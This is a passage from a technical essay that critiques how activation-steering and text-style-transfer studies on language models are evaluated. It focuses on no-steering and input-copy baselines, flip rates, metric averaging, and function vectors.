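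The baseline over the full set should also be one third if the researchers ran every prompt with every target and pooled the results. They list a single best layer and strength for tense as a whole, which suggests that they did. The model always chose the most probable token, so it produced one unsteered sentence per prompt, and the tense of that sentence matched exactly one of the three targets. The unsteered model must then score about 33% on tense, whichever tenses it tends to produce, and about 25% on aspect.

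The success formula then gives a lower limit for the flip rate. Among prompts whose unsteered sentence lacked the target property, the flip rate is the share whose steered sentence has it. The lower limit is calculated as if steering never removed the property from a sentence that already had it. If it sometimes did, the flip rate must have been higher to produce the same efficacy.

| Model and property | Efficacy | Calculated no-steering baseline | Lowest possible flip rate |
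|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, tense | 94% | 33% | 91% |
| Qwen, tense | 96% | 33% | 94% |
| Llama, aspect | 66% | 25% | 55% |
| Qwen, aspect | 51% | 25% | 35% |

Default habits therefore hardly alter the conclusion about tense, but they matter for aspect. Qwen's efficacy on aspect falls 33 points, from 51% on random sentences to 18% in the few-shot tasks. Replacing the 51% with the flip rate of 35% reduces the drop to 17 points. About half of the apparent difficulty of steering aspect in a few-shot prompt could come from successes on the random sentence task that were due to default habits rather than steering.

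The pooled baseline can also hide large differences between targets. If 60 of the 83 unsteered sentences were in the present tense, the baseline would be 72% for the present, and the baselines for the past and future would add up to 28%. Separate unsteered rates for each tense would show whether the baselines differ this much.

One example also raises a doubt about the scoring. When Klerings and colleagues steered Llama towards the future tense, it wrote "I'm going to the store to buy some milk." They present this as an example of steering enforcing the target tense, but grammatically the sentence is in the present progressive.

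### Could any disturbance have changed the tense?

A zero baseline on the repetition task shows that the vector changed the output, but not whether it added a tense or just disrupted the copying. Klerings and colleagues do not report a random-vector control, which would test this.

Their use of several targets is a partial substitute. Suppose the past, present and future vectors all had the same effect, stopping the copying and leaving a sentence in some tense unrelated to the target. Each prompt is run with two targets, the tenses its sentence is not in. If the output is the same in both runs, it can match only one target, so this disruption could succeed on at most half of the items. For aspect, each prompt has three targets, so the limit is one third.

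Qwen's 73% on tense is well above one half, so its vectors must have carried information about the target tense. Its 18% on aspect is below one third, so it could reflect either real steering or a disturbance that only broke the copying. On the random sentence task, the equivalent limits are 33% for tense and 25% for aspect, the same as the calculated baselines, and all four results exceed them.

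For each task and method, the researchers also searched every layer and a range of strengths, and they reported the setting with the highest efficacy. They do not mention choosing it on a separate set of sentences. With around 190 items, an efficacy of 73% has a standard error of about 3 points, so picking the best of hundreds of settings could raise the result by a few points.

The chosen strengths roughly indicate how strongly the copy prompt kept the model in the original tense. With target addition, Llama needed a strength of 5 to steer the tense of random sentences and 15 to steer it during repetition. For aspect, the best strength was 15 in both tasks. Qwen's best strength for tense doubled from 100 to 200, but 200 was the lowest value in its few-shot search, so a weaker vector might have worked as well or better. Strengths can't be compared between the models because Qwen's hidden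 states are much larger than Llama's, so a vector of a given length changes them proportionally less.

### "It is snowing"

Klerings and colleagues also examined a few sentences by hand to find out where in the text the vector has to go. In the clearest example, Klerings and colleagues gave Llama the repetitions "He is crying" and "We were having dinner", followed by a single "It is snowing." The target was the past tense. They added the vector at eight different places:

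| Where they added the vector | Output with target addition |
|---|---|
| All verb tokens in the prompt sentence | It was snowing. |
| Last verb token in the prompt sentence | It is snowing. |
| End of the prompt sentence | It is snowing. |
| Final token of the prompt | It is snowing. |
| Final token at every step of generation | It was a day... |
| Generated token before the verb | It was snowing. |
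| First generated verb token | It is snowing. |
| All generated verb tokens | It is snowing. |

At five of the eight places, the model returned the sentence unchanged. The scorer correctly counts these outputs as failures because the target was the past tense. If the target had been the present tense, the same outputs would have counted as successes.

Some of the failures occur because the vector is added too late. The hidden state at "It" determines the next token, so adding a vector there can change "is" to "was". Adding it at "is" can't change that verb, because the model has already written it.

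The success in the first row is more surprising, since the researchers altered only the prompt and left the generation alone. Changing only the last verb token wasn't enough. One explanation is that the model still copied, but copied the altered representation of the verb, which now carried the past tense. If so, copying and steering don't always compete, and a copy prompt can pass the vector's effect on to the output. The paper offers a compatible but less specific explanation, that repetition relies on continuing a pattern.

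The row that begins "It was a day..." seems to match the placement in the main experiments, where the researchers also added the vector at the last position at every step. The output has the right tense and a verb, so it would count towards efficacy unless it went on to repeat itself, even though it no longer mentions the snow. In the other printed example from the repetition task, Llama turned "He has thought about this." into "He had not thought about anything else." That also counts as a success, although it reverses the meaning. The efficacy figures measure how often the tense changed, and some of the successes would be poor edits of the original sentence.

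### When copying the input gives the target tense

The safeguard is weaker in the temporal translation task, because the input and the expected output have different verb forms. An output can count as a success even if the vector did not produce the target property. The correct translation may already have that property, or the model may ignore the examples and copy an input that has it.

The printed aspect examples avoid both problems. In one, the prompt teaches the model to turn the perfect progressive into the perfect, and the new sentence is "He has been earning a six figure salary." Unsteered, Qwen wrote "He has earned a six figure salary." When steered towards the progressive, it wrote "He is earning a six figure salary." This is good evidence that the vector works, because neither copying the sentence nor doing the task correctly would have counted as successful steering.

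In the printed tense example, the prompt changes "He was crying" to "He is crying" and "We were having dinner" to "We are having dinner", then gives "It was snowing." The unsteered model correctly answered "It is snowing." When the researchers added a vector for the past tense just before the verb, the model wrote "It was snowing", which is in the target tense but is also an exact copy of the input. The vector may have produced the past tense, or it may have disrupted the conversion to the present tense so that the model simply repeated the sentence. Steering the same prompt towards the future would distinguish these explanations, because "It will be snowing" is neither a copy of the input nor the correct answer to the prompt.

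It isn't clear how often this affects the main results. The rule excludes samples whose "source feature value" equals the target, but the appendix does not define the source for this task. If it means the tense of the input, the snow example would be excluded, but correct translations could match the target without any steering. In the worst case, where every translation changes the tense, an unsteered model would succeed on half the items. If the source means the tense of the expected translation, a model can't succeed by translating correctly, but it can succeed on at least some items by copying the input.

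The example also weakens one of the paper's conclusions. In the case study, steering the prompt worked for repetition but not for translation, and Klerings and colleagues attribute the difference to the more complex grammar that translation requires. But the verb in this example's prompt was already in the past tense, so there was little reason to expect that adding the past-tense vector would change the output. The case study also used only three examples for each few-shot task. A fair comparison would need inputs that lack the target tense for both repetition and translation.

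### Why similarity is higher in the few-shot tasks

The researchers measured how far steering changed the topic by comparing steered and unsteered outputs with BERTScore, the similarity measure described earlier. They included only successfully steered outputs, so unchanged copies could not raise the average on the repetition task. The scores were 0.56 for random sentences, 0.69 for repetition and 0.77 for temporal translation, averaged over both models and both properties.

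These differences reflect the prompts more than the vectors. A few-shot prompt specifies the content of the answer, so both outputs tend to mention the same person and event. An open prompt specifies almost nothing, so a small change in the first words can lead to an unrelated sentence. Klerings and colleagues give much the same explanation. The differences therefore don't show that a vector is gentler when the model is copying.

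The comparison is less direct because it includes only successful outputs. In the few-shot tasks, this leaves out the many sentences on which steering failed, and those that remain may be the ones for which a small change was enough. The paper also doesn't give the score for a perfect edit, such as "It is snowing" against "It was snowing", or for two unrelated sentences, so it's hard to judge whether 0.69 means that most of the sentence stayed the same.

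### Other experiments on steering grammar

The probe-based scoring comes from an earlier experiment with a stricter definition of success. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) steered tense, number and gender while Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B translated between languages. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each hidden state into a sum of many directions, called features, only a few of which are active at once. They steered by setting one feature, such as a plural feature, to an unusually high or low value.

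A translation normally keeps the tense of the original, so it could count as a success just because the input already had the target tense. Brinkmann and colleagues avoided this by translating each sentence with and without the intervention. They counted a success only if the probe gave the two translations different labels, so an output that would have had the target property without the intervention did not count. Their definition of efficacy therefore includes the paired comparison from the previous section. Klerings and colleagues adopted the probes but counted outputs with the target property instead of changed labels. On random sentences, the stricter rule would have excluded the third of outputs that match the target tense just by copying the input.

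Counting changed labels can also mislead, because degenerate text can change a label. Brinkmann and colleagues acknowledge that some interventions produced degenerate text, but their definition of efficacy doesn't exclude it. Klerings and colleagues improved the measure by subtracting degenerate outputs. Using both rules together would be better than using either alone.

In a parallel experiment on tense, *TenseLoC* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2025) also steered Llama-3.1-8B with sparse-autoencoder features. In its multiple-choice test, the model had to complete "Yesterday, the dog ___ at the mailman" with "barks", "barked" or "will bark". The word "yesterday" already calls for the past tense, so the model can often succeed without steering, and knowing its unsteered accuracy can greatly change how the steered result is read. *TenseLoC* reports that accuracy, which puts the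 prompt's contribution in the *measured* grade.

They boosted the tense features in six ways, multiplying them by 2 or 5 at layer 15, at layer 16 or at both. The averages here are calculated from their results:

| Target tense in English | Unsteered | Average of six boosted settings | Best boosted setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 81% | 81% | 84% |
| Present | 39% | 43% | 50% |
| Future | 76% | 80% | 85% |

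Steering brings accuracy on the past tense to 84%, only 3 points above the baseline. With 500 test prompts, that is a net gain of 15 answers. If steering corrected 40 answers and spoiled 25, McNemar's test would give a statistic of 3.5, short of the 3.84 needed for significance. The gains of 11 points for the present and 9 for the future are more convincing, although they come from whichever of the six settings scored best on the test questions themselves.

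Tumurchuluun and colleagues also ran controls in which they passed the hidden states through an autoencoder without boosting any feature. Their own autoencoder left accuracy almost unchanged. An existing one, which reconstructed the hidden states less accurately, reduced accuracy to between 9% and 14%. A disturbance unrelated to tense can thus change the score far more than steering does.

In German, suppressing a tense feature sometimes raised accuracy as much as boosting it, though the two should have opposite effects. Without steering, the model chose the correct present-tense verb 60% of the time. Doubling the present-tense features at layer 16 raised this to 71%, and cutting them to a tenth raised it to 72%. For the past tense at the same layer, boosting raised accuracy from 63% to 65%, and suppression raised it to 67%. These gains are poor evidence that the English tense features control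 tense in German, because boosting and suppression had such similar effects. The past-tense results at layer 15 are closer to what we would expect, with 68% accuracy after the strongest boost and 63% after suppression.

Copying is a more direct concern in the part of the study that locates tense within the model. The prompt gives a full sentence, "Lily the cat relaxed on the mat and she ate an apple", then repeats it, stopping before "ate". Tumurchuluun and colleagues added noise to the input representations that carry the tense, then restored the original activations one layer at a time. Restoring the output of the attention heads around layer 16 recovered the most probability for the correct verb. But the model can copy "ate" from the first sentence, so these layers may be important for copying, for tense or for both.

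Copying is unlikely to explain the whole result. The researchers also gave the model single sentences with nothing to repeat, and the autoencoder features separated the three tenses best at layers 15 and 16. This supports the claim that these layers represent tense, but it doesn't show how much of the recovery on the repeated sentence depended on that representation. A prompt with a different verb in each sentence would be a better test, because the model could then copy the tense from the first sentence but not the verb.

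## Changing sentiment and style while keeping the content

Text style transfer means rewriting a sentence in another style without changing its content, for example by making a negative review positive or a casual message formal. Keeping the content is half of this task, whereas keeping the rest of the sentence intact was a secondary concern in the tense experiments. Since at least 2019, researchers in this field have scored copying the input as if it were a competing system. Their results show how a copy scores on each measure and how easily a combined score can reward copying. Some steering studies now use the same measures.

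### What a copy scores

Dai, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Style Transformer*, tested their system on 1,000 short Yelp reviews, half positive and half negative. The system had to reverse the sentiment of each review and keep as much of the other information as possible. Given "the food's ok, the service is among the worst i have encountered", it wrote "the food's delicious, the service is among the best i have encountered".

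The evaluation used three automatic measures. Style accuracy is the share of outputs that a classifier assigns to the target sentiment. Self-BLEU measures word overlap between output and input, here on a scale from 0 to 100. Perplexity is a rough measure of fluency based on how improbable the text is under a language model, and lower is better.

A system that returns every sentence unchanged has a self-BLEU of 100. It also does well on fluency, because its output is text that people wrote. Its perplexity was 41, compared with 73 and 90 for the two versions of Style Transformer. It fails only on style accuracy, which was 3.8%.

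Every input has the wrong sentiment, so a copy can't truly succeed on style. The 3.8% comes from sentences on which the classifier disagreed with the original labels. The score for copying varies with the data and the classifier. *On Learning Text Style Transfer with Direct Rewards* (2020) reports 4.1% for copying on Yelp and between 5.3% and 21.1% on its other datasets. A system with a style accuracy of 25% would be well above copying on Yelp but only slightly above it where copying gets 21.1%.

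### How copying came to be scored as a system

*The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation* (Pang, 2019) reports that the first studies, from 2017, used style accuracy as their only automatic measure. Copying the input would have scored close to zero, but a system could score well while ignoring its input. For example, one system in Dai and colleagues' comparison retrieves an existing sentence with the target sentiment. Its style accuracy was 92.6% and its self-BLEU was 0.7.

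From 2018, researchers added measures of content preservation to catch this kind of failure, but a copy of the input scores well on them. *Reinforcement Learning Based Text Style Transfer without Parallel Training Corpus* (2019) notes that unchanged sentences have the best content preservation but poor transfer strength.

Copying the input can score well even when outputs are compared with human rewrites. Li and colleagues collected such rewrites for 1,000 Yelp sentences in 2018. When Pang scored the unchanged inputs against them, the inputs had a BLEU of 31.4, compared with 22.5 for the best published system. Pang suggested that either the published systems had not surpassed copying or BLEU was not a good measure of style transfer by itself. Dai and colleagues found the same pattern, with 23 for the copied inputs and 20.3 for their best system.

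One of their printed examples shows how this can happen. The input is "everything is fresh and so delicious!" and the human rewrite is "everything was so stale." Style Transformer produced "everything is overcooked and so cold!", which has the right sentiment but shares only "everything" and "so" with the human rewrite. The unchanged input shares the same two words. A correct change raises BLEU only if the system happens to choose the same words as the human writer. A system that changes more than it needs to will lose shared words and score below the copy.

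Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, provide evidence that both of Pang's explanations were partly right. They replaced BLEU with a similarity measure based on word embeddings, which gives some credit for different words with similar meanings. On a dataset of formal and informal sentences, copying the input still scored 80.1, while two leading systems scored 49.1 and 47.7. Human raters judged fewer than a quarter of those systems' outputs to be paraphrases of the inputs. So BLEU was a crude measure, but the systems also lost a lot of content. Their style accuracy was about 78%, compared with 5.2% for copying.

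The copy's score also helps compare papers. A copy of a given test set is the same text in every study, so any change in its score must come from the scoring or the reference texts. Copies of the Yelp sentences have a BLEU of 31.4 in Pang's results, 23 in Dai and colleagues' and 22.5 in *On Learning Text Style Transfer with Direct Rewards*. Pang calculated BLEU with a different program from the one Dai and colleagues used. A system with a BLEU of 25 would score higher than copying in the last two papers but well below it in Pang's. Ostheimer, Nagda and colleagues (2023), in *A Call for Standardization and Validation of Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, reviewed 89 papers and found none that fully described its BLEU settings.

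Comparing the output with the input is still common. It was the most frequent measure of content preservation in that review, and *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) includes it as the option for data without human rewrites.

### Which average exposes a copy

Readers usually want a single score for style and content, and how well a copy scores depends on which average they use. The averages below are calculated from the Yelp results of Dai and colleagues. CycleRL and MultiDecoder are two earlier systems in their comparison.

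| System | Style accuracy | Self-BLEU | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input copy | 3.8 | 100 | 51.9 | 19.5 | 7.3 |
| Style Transformer (multi-class version) | 87.7 | 54.9 | 71.3 | 69.4 | 67.5 |
| CycleRL | 88.0 | 7.2 | 47.6 | 25.2 | 13.3 |
| MultiDecoder | 49.8 | 37.9 | 43.9 | 43.4 | 43.0 |

Copying beats CycleRL and MultiDecoder on the arithmetic mean, and it would rank above four of the ten real systems in the full comparison. On the geometric mean, it ranks below every system except the one that only retrieves sentences. The harmonic mean gives the same order at the bottom of the ranking but lowers the copy's score further, because a harmonic mean can never be more than twice the lower of the two scores. The multi-class version of Style Transformer scores about the same on all three means because its two scores are closer together.

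The geometric and harmonic means still have the weakness described earlier when researchers average each measure before combining them. Krishna and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately useless system. For each formality sentence, it either returned the input, with a probability of 0.4, or picked a random sentence in the target style. They took the geometric mean of style accuracy, similarity and fluency:

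| System | Geometric mean of the three averages | Average of the product for each sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Copy or random sentence | 58.9 | 7.3 |
| UNMT | 58.7 | 20.0 |
| DLSM | 58.5 | 18.6 |

The useless system matched the two leading systems, UNMT and DLSM, on the first score but fell far behind them on the second. Only 3 of the 23 earlier papers that Krishna and colleagues surveyed reported absolute performance with scores combined sentence by sentence.

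### Language models that return the sentence unchanged

When Dai and colleagues removed the part of the training that rewarded the target style, their model quickly learned to return its input, with a style accuracy of 3.3%. A modern language model can transfer style without special training, but it may also copy its input. In *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer*, Lai, Hangya and Fraser (2024) asked LLaMA-3 to make polite sentences impolite and found that 34% of its outputs were identical to the input.

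To change this, they identified neurons, single units in the model's layers, that were strongly active for one style but not for the other. They then set the neurons for the source style to zero while the model wrote. This removes activity instead of adding a steering vector, but the evaluation problem is the same, and Lai and colleagues report the unmodified model's accuracy on the same tasks:

| Rewrite | Unmodified model | Source-style neurons off |
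|---|---|---|
| Informal to formal | 80.0% | 80.5% |
| Formal to informal | 11.2% | 13.6% |
| Impolite to polite | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Polite to impolite | 14.8% | 19.4% |

The intervention adds about half a point when making text formal or polite, where scores are high, and 2.4 to 4.6 points in the reverse directions. Without the middle column, it would seem excellent at making text formal or polite and poor at the reverse. The large differences between directions existed before the intervention, probably because the model tends to write formally and politely by default. Switching off the neurons also made the text less fluent, which Lai and colleagues addressed with a separate change to how the model chooses words.

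Copying doesn't explain most of the failures on impoliteness. If the 34% and 14.8% figures describe the same test sentences, at least 51% of the outputs differed from the input but did not count as impolite. An evaluator who only checked for exact copies would miss these failures.

Lai and colleagues also tried three existing ways of selecting neurons, which improved on the unmodified model only in content preservation. They measured content preservation by the similarity between output and input, so the result could mean that the model rewrote sentences more faithfully or that it changed fewer of them.

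### Subramani's sentence vectors

In the experiments so far, the model could copy the sentence from its prompt. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) put the sentence into a vector instead. They used the smallest version of GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and changed sentiment in three steps.

1. They started with a random vector, added it to the hidden states, and adjusted it by gradient descent until the model assigned the highest possible probability to a chosen sentence. The model's weights stayed fixed. Given only this vector and a marker for the start of a text, GPT-2 reproduced the sentence almost perfectly, with BLEU scores above 99 at the best settings.
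2. They made such vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative Yelp sentences and subtracted the average of one group from the average of the other. The result is an offset that points from negative to positive, or the other way round.
3. To rewrite a new sentence, they found its own vector and added a multiple of the offset:

z_new = z_sentence + λ × (mean of target vectors − mean of source vectors)

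Subramani and colleagues call the vector for a single sentence a steering vector, but it makes the model reproduce that sentence, as a copy prompt does in other methods. The offset is meant to change the sentiment, and λ is its steering strength. When λ is zero, the method reproduces the input, so the no-steering baseline and the input-copy baseline are nearly identical by construction.

The printed examples show what happens as λ increases:

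| λ | Positive input: "the taste is excellent!" | Negative input: "the desserts were very bland." |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 1.0 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | "the taste is bitter and bitter taste is bitter taste is bitter" | "the desserts were very tasty." |
| 2.0 | "the taste is unpleasant." | "the desserts were very tasty." |

Of the ten inputs that Subramani and colleagues print, the same seven came back unchanged at steering strengths of 0.5 and 1.0. By 2.0, all ten had changed.

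This happens because Subramani and colleagues always took the most probable next token. The vector found for a sentence makes each of that sentence's tokens the most probable one at its position, often by a wide margin. A small offset may raise the probability of "unpleasant" and lower that of "excellent", but the output stays the same until "unpleasant" becomes the more probable word. Once a word changes, the model predicts the following words from a different beginning, so the rest of the sentence can change abruptly.

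Other results in the paper fit this explanation. When the researchers moved gradually from the vector for "all was hot and good." to the vector for an unrelated sentence, the output did not change until they were more than 30% of the way there. They also found eight vectors for each of 64 sentences by starting from different random values, and the average of the eight reproduced the sentence with a BLEU of 99.4. They describe a radius around each vector within which the model generates the same sentence.

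An unchanged output shows only that the offset was too small to change a word. Comparing the probabilities of "excellent" and "unpleasant" at λ = 0.5 would show whether the offset was already having the intended effect, as in the myopia example of Pres and colleagues.

Subramani and colleagues plotted style accuracy against self-BLEU for ten values of λ between 0.25 and 10. These measures have to be read together because the method starts from a near-perfect copy of the input. At λ = 0.5, both sentences in the table above would have a self-BLEU of 100 and no success on style, the same scores as an exact copy. It is therefore more useful to compare the style accuracy of methods with similar self-BLEU. On the plot, the method was roughly level with an early system trained specifically for this task, and Subramani and colleagues say that the best methods from machine translation did much better.

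Even the paired scores can hide differences between sentences. The offset turned "fries aren't worth coming back" into "fries are good." at λ = 0.5, while "i highly recommend this place!" was still unchanged at λ = 1.5. At a single value of λ, some outputs may be exact copies and others may have lost most of their content, and the averages would resemble those of a system that edits every sentence lightly. Krishna and colleagues' useless system got its high score in the same way. One solution would be to find the smallest λ that changes each sentence's sentiment and measure that sentence's overlap at that value.

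The examples give some evidence that the offset did more than disrupt the output, although a random offset of the same length would have been a useful control. At λ = 2.0, four of the five positive inputs became clearly negative and four of the five negative inputs became clearly positive, which a disturbance unrelated to sentiment would be unlikely to produce. However, the content often changed too, as when "it was delicious!" became "it was a very bad night."

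The same paper's results on 19 rewriting tasks from the StylePTB dataset are harder to interpret. Subramani and colleagues set λ to only 0.25 for these tasks and scored the outputs by BLEU-1, which counts the single words shared with a correct rewrite, regardless of order. One task moves a prepositional phrase from the front of a sentence to the back, such as changing "In June the shop closed" to "The shop closed in June". The two versions contain the same words, so an unchanged copy would score close to 1.0. The method scored 0.819, more than twice the 0.398 of a version of GPT-2 that other researchers had trained for the task. The design allows copying, and without a score for unchanged copies, we can't tell how many phrases the method moved.

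### Style without a sentence to rewrite

In many steering experiments on style, the model writes a new text instead of rewriting an existing one. This removes the obvious opportunity to copy, but the model's default habits and other influences of the input remain.

In *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024) steered Alpaca-7B towards sentiments, emotions and Shakespearean English. Each vector was a difference of means between texts in the target style and texts in the other styles. They tested the vectors on 50 factual prompts, such as "Who painted the Mona Lisa?", and 49 subjective ones, such as "Describe a piece of artwork."

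Sentiment and emotion scores shifted on the subjective prompts but hardly moved on the factual ones. Answers to factual questions can express little sentiment or emotion, so a steering vector has little to change. Pooling all 99 prompts would have cut the average effect roughly in half, just as including items that already match the target tense reduces the average gain in a tense experiment. Reporting the two groups separately avoided this.

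Most of these prompts contain no sentiment for the model to copy, but some outputs may still reflect its default habits. Asked for a holiday anecdote, the model steered towards positive sentiment described a great time at the beach, as an unsteered model might well have done. The model steered towards negative sentiment described racist abuse and a physical attack, which is much less likely to be a default. The reference line in the plots comes from the unsteered model with an added instruction to answer in the target style. Konen and colleagues say this instruction barely changed the sentiment of the model's default output, so the line is probably close to a no-steering baseline for sentiment. The instruction had a much larger effect on emotions, so the line can't be used as a no-steering baseline there.

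Author style is harder to separate from the input. Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, had Qwen3-4B write a scientific paper's abstract from an outline, in its author's style. They built each author's steering vector by comparing the author's real abstracts with neutral ones the model wrote for the same papers, so that subtraction would remove the topic and leave the style. They also trained a network to predict a vector from three sample abstracts. They scored the results by whether a classifier could identify each generated abstract's author from among 203 candidates.

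| | Authors seen in training | New authors |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0% | 22.9% |
| Vector from the author's abstracts | 34.5% | 26.2% |
| Vector predicted by the network | 35.0% | 28.4% |
| The author's real abstract | 53.2% | 41.5% |

The 35.0% score is far above the 0.5% expected from random guessing among the 203 authors, but only 4 points above the unsteered model, which reached 31.0% without any information about the author. Each researcher tends to write about the same subjects, so the classifier could often identify them from the topic in the outline. This affects the score in the same way as verbatim copying, because the input already contains much of the information the classifier uses.

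This study is graded *measured* because it includes a no-steering baseline, which also changes the size of the result considerably. For authors seen in training, the vectors closed about a sixth of the gap between the unsteered model and the real abstracts. The 3.5-point gain from the first kind of vector is a net gain of seven papers out of 203. By McNemar's test, that would be significant only if steering had changed the classifier's output on no more than 11 papers. The results for new authors are in the same direction, with a larger gain of 18 papers out of 328 for the predicted vectors.

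The baseline can't show whether the vectors captured each author's style or just made the abstracts sound more like human writing. Popp and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a control for this. One control would be to steer with another author's vector, which should raise the score about as much if the effect is only a general shift towards human writing.

### How much overlap a good rewrite should have

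One reasonable objection to treating similarity to the input with suspicion is that a good rewrite should resemble the original. The rewrite "the desserts were very tasty." keeps four of the five words in its input, and it would be wrong to mark it down for that. Untouched Yelp sentences also get high BLEU scores against human rewrites, which shows that people keep some of the original wording when they rewrite.

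Those scores can help to estimate how much of the input the human rewrites keep. BLEU between two single texts hardly depends on which one is the reference, apart from some effect of length. In Dai and colleagues' results, the inputs score 23 against the human rewrites, so the human rewrites would score roughly 23 against the inputs. The multi-class Style Transformer has a self-BLEU of 54.9, so it keeps considerably more of the original wording than people did. That may be fine, because a minimal edit can be an excellent rewrite. But a system can clearly do the task well with a self-BLEU far below 100, and a higher self-BLEU is not always better.

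Changing a sentence's sentiment always changes some of its content. Replacing "excellent" with "unpleasant", for example, changes what the sentence says about the food. For this reason, Krishna and colleagues left sentiment out of their tests and used only tasks where the meaning can stay the same. The survey *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) reports Tikhonov and colleagues' argument that style accuracy and BLEU against the input are entangled because style and meaning are entangled. Rewarding overlap with the input therefore partly rewards failing to change the sentiment.

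One proposed solution is to mask the words that express the style in both texts before comparing them. Mir and colleagues replaced these words with a placeholder. The sentences "the desserts were very tasty" and "the desserts were very bland" would then be identical, and a correct edit would no longer lower the similarity score. But it is hard to decide which words to mask. In Pang's example of turning Dickens into modern prose, the name "Oliver" is so common in Dickens that an automatic method would treat it as a feature of his style and mask it. The evaluation would then miss a rewrite that changed Oliver to Karl. Ostheimer and colleagues found no other paper that had adopted Mir and colleagues' masking approach.

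The remedy mentioned earlier avoids this difficulty by comparing content only where the required property changed. The sentence about tasty desserts then gets credit for the four words it keeps, and the unchanged sentence gets no credit even though it keeps all five.

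## Word tasks and output language

When the input is a single word, copying seems to offer little advantage, except where both languages spell the word the same way or the scoring rule accepts partial matches. A model that answers "What is the French for *dog*?" with "dog", for example, is wrong. Experiments on output language have a different weakness, because a copied English sentence keeps all of its meaning and fails only on language.

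### How a function vector works

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, showed that a vector can make a model perform a task without any instruction or example in the prompt. A function vector comes from the model's own activity on a few-shot prompt. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they built it in three steps:

1. They gave the model prompts with ten examples of a task, such as English words and their French translations, and averaged the output of each attention head at the last token.
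2. They shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the first step and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.
3. They picked the ten heads with the largest average rise across tasks. The function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task.

Three of the ten heads also behave like the induction heads that copy repeated text, so part of the copying mechanism contributes to these vectors. Several of the other heads do not show this behaviour on repeated random tokens.

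Todd and colleagues added the vector to the hidden state of the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. They tested it on zero-shot prompts, which contain only the query word in a question-and-answer format, and on prompts with shuffled examples. The first two columns of figures are their averages over six tasks, and the last two are calculated from the first two. As before, the lowest possible flip rate is what the rate would be if steering never turned a right answer wrong.

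| Model and prompt | No steering | With vector | Gain | Lowest possible flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, zero-shot | 5.5% | 57.5% | 52.0 points | 55% |
| GPT-J, shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% | 51.7 points | 85% |
| GPT-NeoX, zero-shot | 6.7% | 57.1% | 50.4 points | 54% |
| GPT-NeoX, shuffled examples | 32.5% | 90.7% | 58.2 points | 86% |
| Llama 2 70B, zero-shot | 8.2% | 83.8% | 75.6 points | 82% |
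| Llama 2 70B, shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% | 44.2 points | 93% |

With the vector added, GPT-J's success rate is 33 points higher on prompts with shuffled examples than on prompts without examples, but the vector raises it by almost the same amount on both. The difference comes from the prompt. Ten French words or ten capital cities show what kind of answer is expected, even when they are matched to the wrong inputs, and the model can sometimes work out the task from them. The vector does correct a larger share of the remaining failures on prompts with shuffled examples, so the examples may also make the vector more effective.

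This experiment falls in the *measured* grade because of its no-steering figures. The test set includes only queries that the model answered correctly after ten proper examples, but Todd and colleagues found similar results for GPT-J without this filter.

### When a copied word is the right answer

Many English words have the same spelling in French, including "table", "surprise" and "important". Todd and colleagues removed cognates from their translation data, which left 4,705 pairs for French, 5,154 for German and 5,200 for Spanish, but they don't define "cognates". Language teachers use the term for words that look alike, and removing those would remove the identical pairs. Linguists use it for words with a common ancestor, such as "night" and "nuit", so a filter that strictly followed their definition could leave in a borrowed word like "table".

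The scoring rule also matters. In the main experiments, Todd and colleagues compared the model's most probable next token with the first token of the answer. Other evaluations accept any output that contains the answer. Each rule lets different copies through, as these illustrative pairs show:

| Task | Query | Correct answer | Copy passes on first token | Copy passes if it contains the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
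| English to French | table | table | Yes | Yes |
| Past tense | cut | cut | Yes | Yes |
| Country to capital | Mexico | Mexico City | Yes | No |
| Word to category | goldfish | fish | No | Yes |
| First letter | apple | A | No | Yes, if case is ignored |
| Singular to plural | card | cards | No | No |

Results in the first-token column depend on how the model splits words into tokens. "Card" and "cards" are usually single tokens, so a copy of one doesn't match the other. A rarer noun may split into several tokens, and its singular and plural can then begin with the same token.

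For any word task, an evaluator could calculate the maximum score from copying using only the word list. The country data has 197 country-capital pairs, and about ten capitals share the country's name or begin with it, such as Singapore, Luxembourg and Panama City. If all of them are in the list, a model that repeated every country would score about 5%. In one of Todd and colleagues' experiments, the function vector for capitals reached 83% on GPT-J. Copying could account for at most about 5 of those points, even if the vector made the model copy more.

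Todd and colleagues also placed the query words in ordinary sentences and checked whether the first few tokens of the continuation contained the complete answer. For English to French, GPT-J gave the translation at most 0.3% of the time on any of five sentences without the vector, and between 19% and 51% of the time with it. The unsteered model usually continued with an English definition, so neither copying nor the model's default behavior explains much of this result.

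Habit matters more for capital cities:

| Prompt | No steering | With vector | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A couple of years ago I visited [country], and" | 3.9% | 56.7% | 52.8 points |
| "If you ever travel to [country], you have to visit" | 23.2% | 70.4% | 47.2 points |
| "When you think of [country]," | 7.4% | 72.4% | 65.0 points |

Travel advice often mentions the capital anyway. The second prompt scores almost 14 points higher than the first on success but about 6 points lower on the gain.

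In the most convincing of these tests, the prompt is "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", while the vector pushes the model towards an antonym of x. A model that followed the prompt or repeated x would not give the antonym. GPT-J gave it 2.4% of the time without the vector and 52.7% of the time with it. For "erroneous", adding the vector changed the continuation from "wrong" to "correct".

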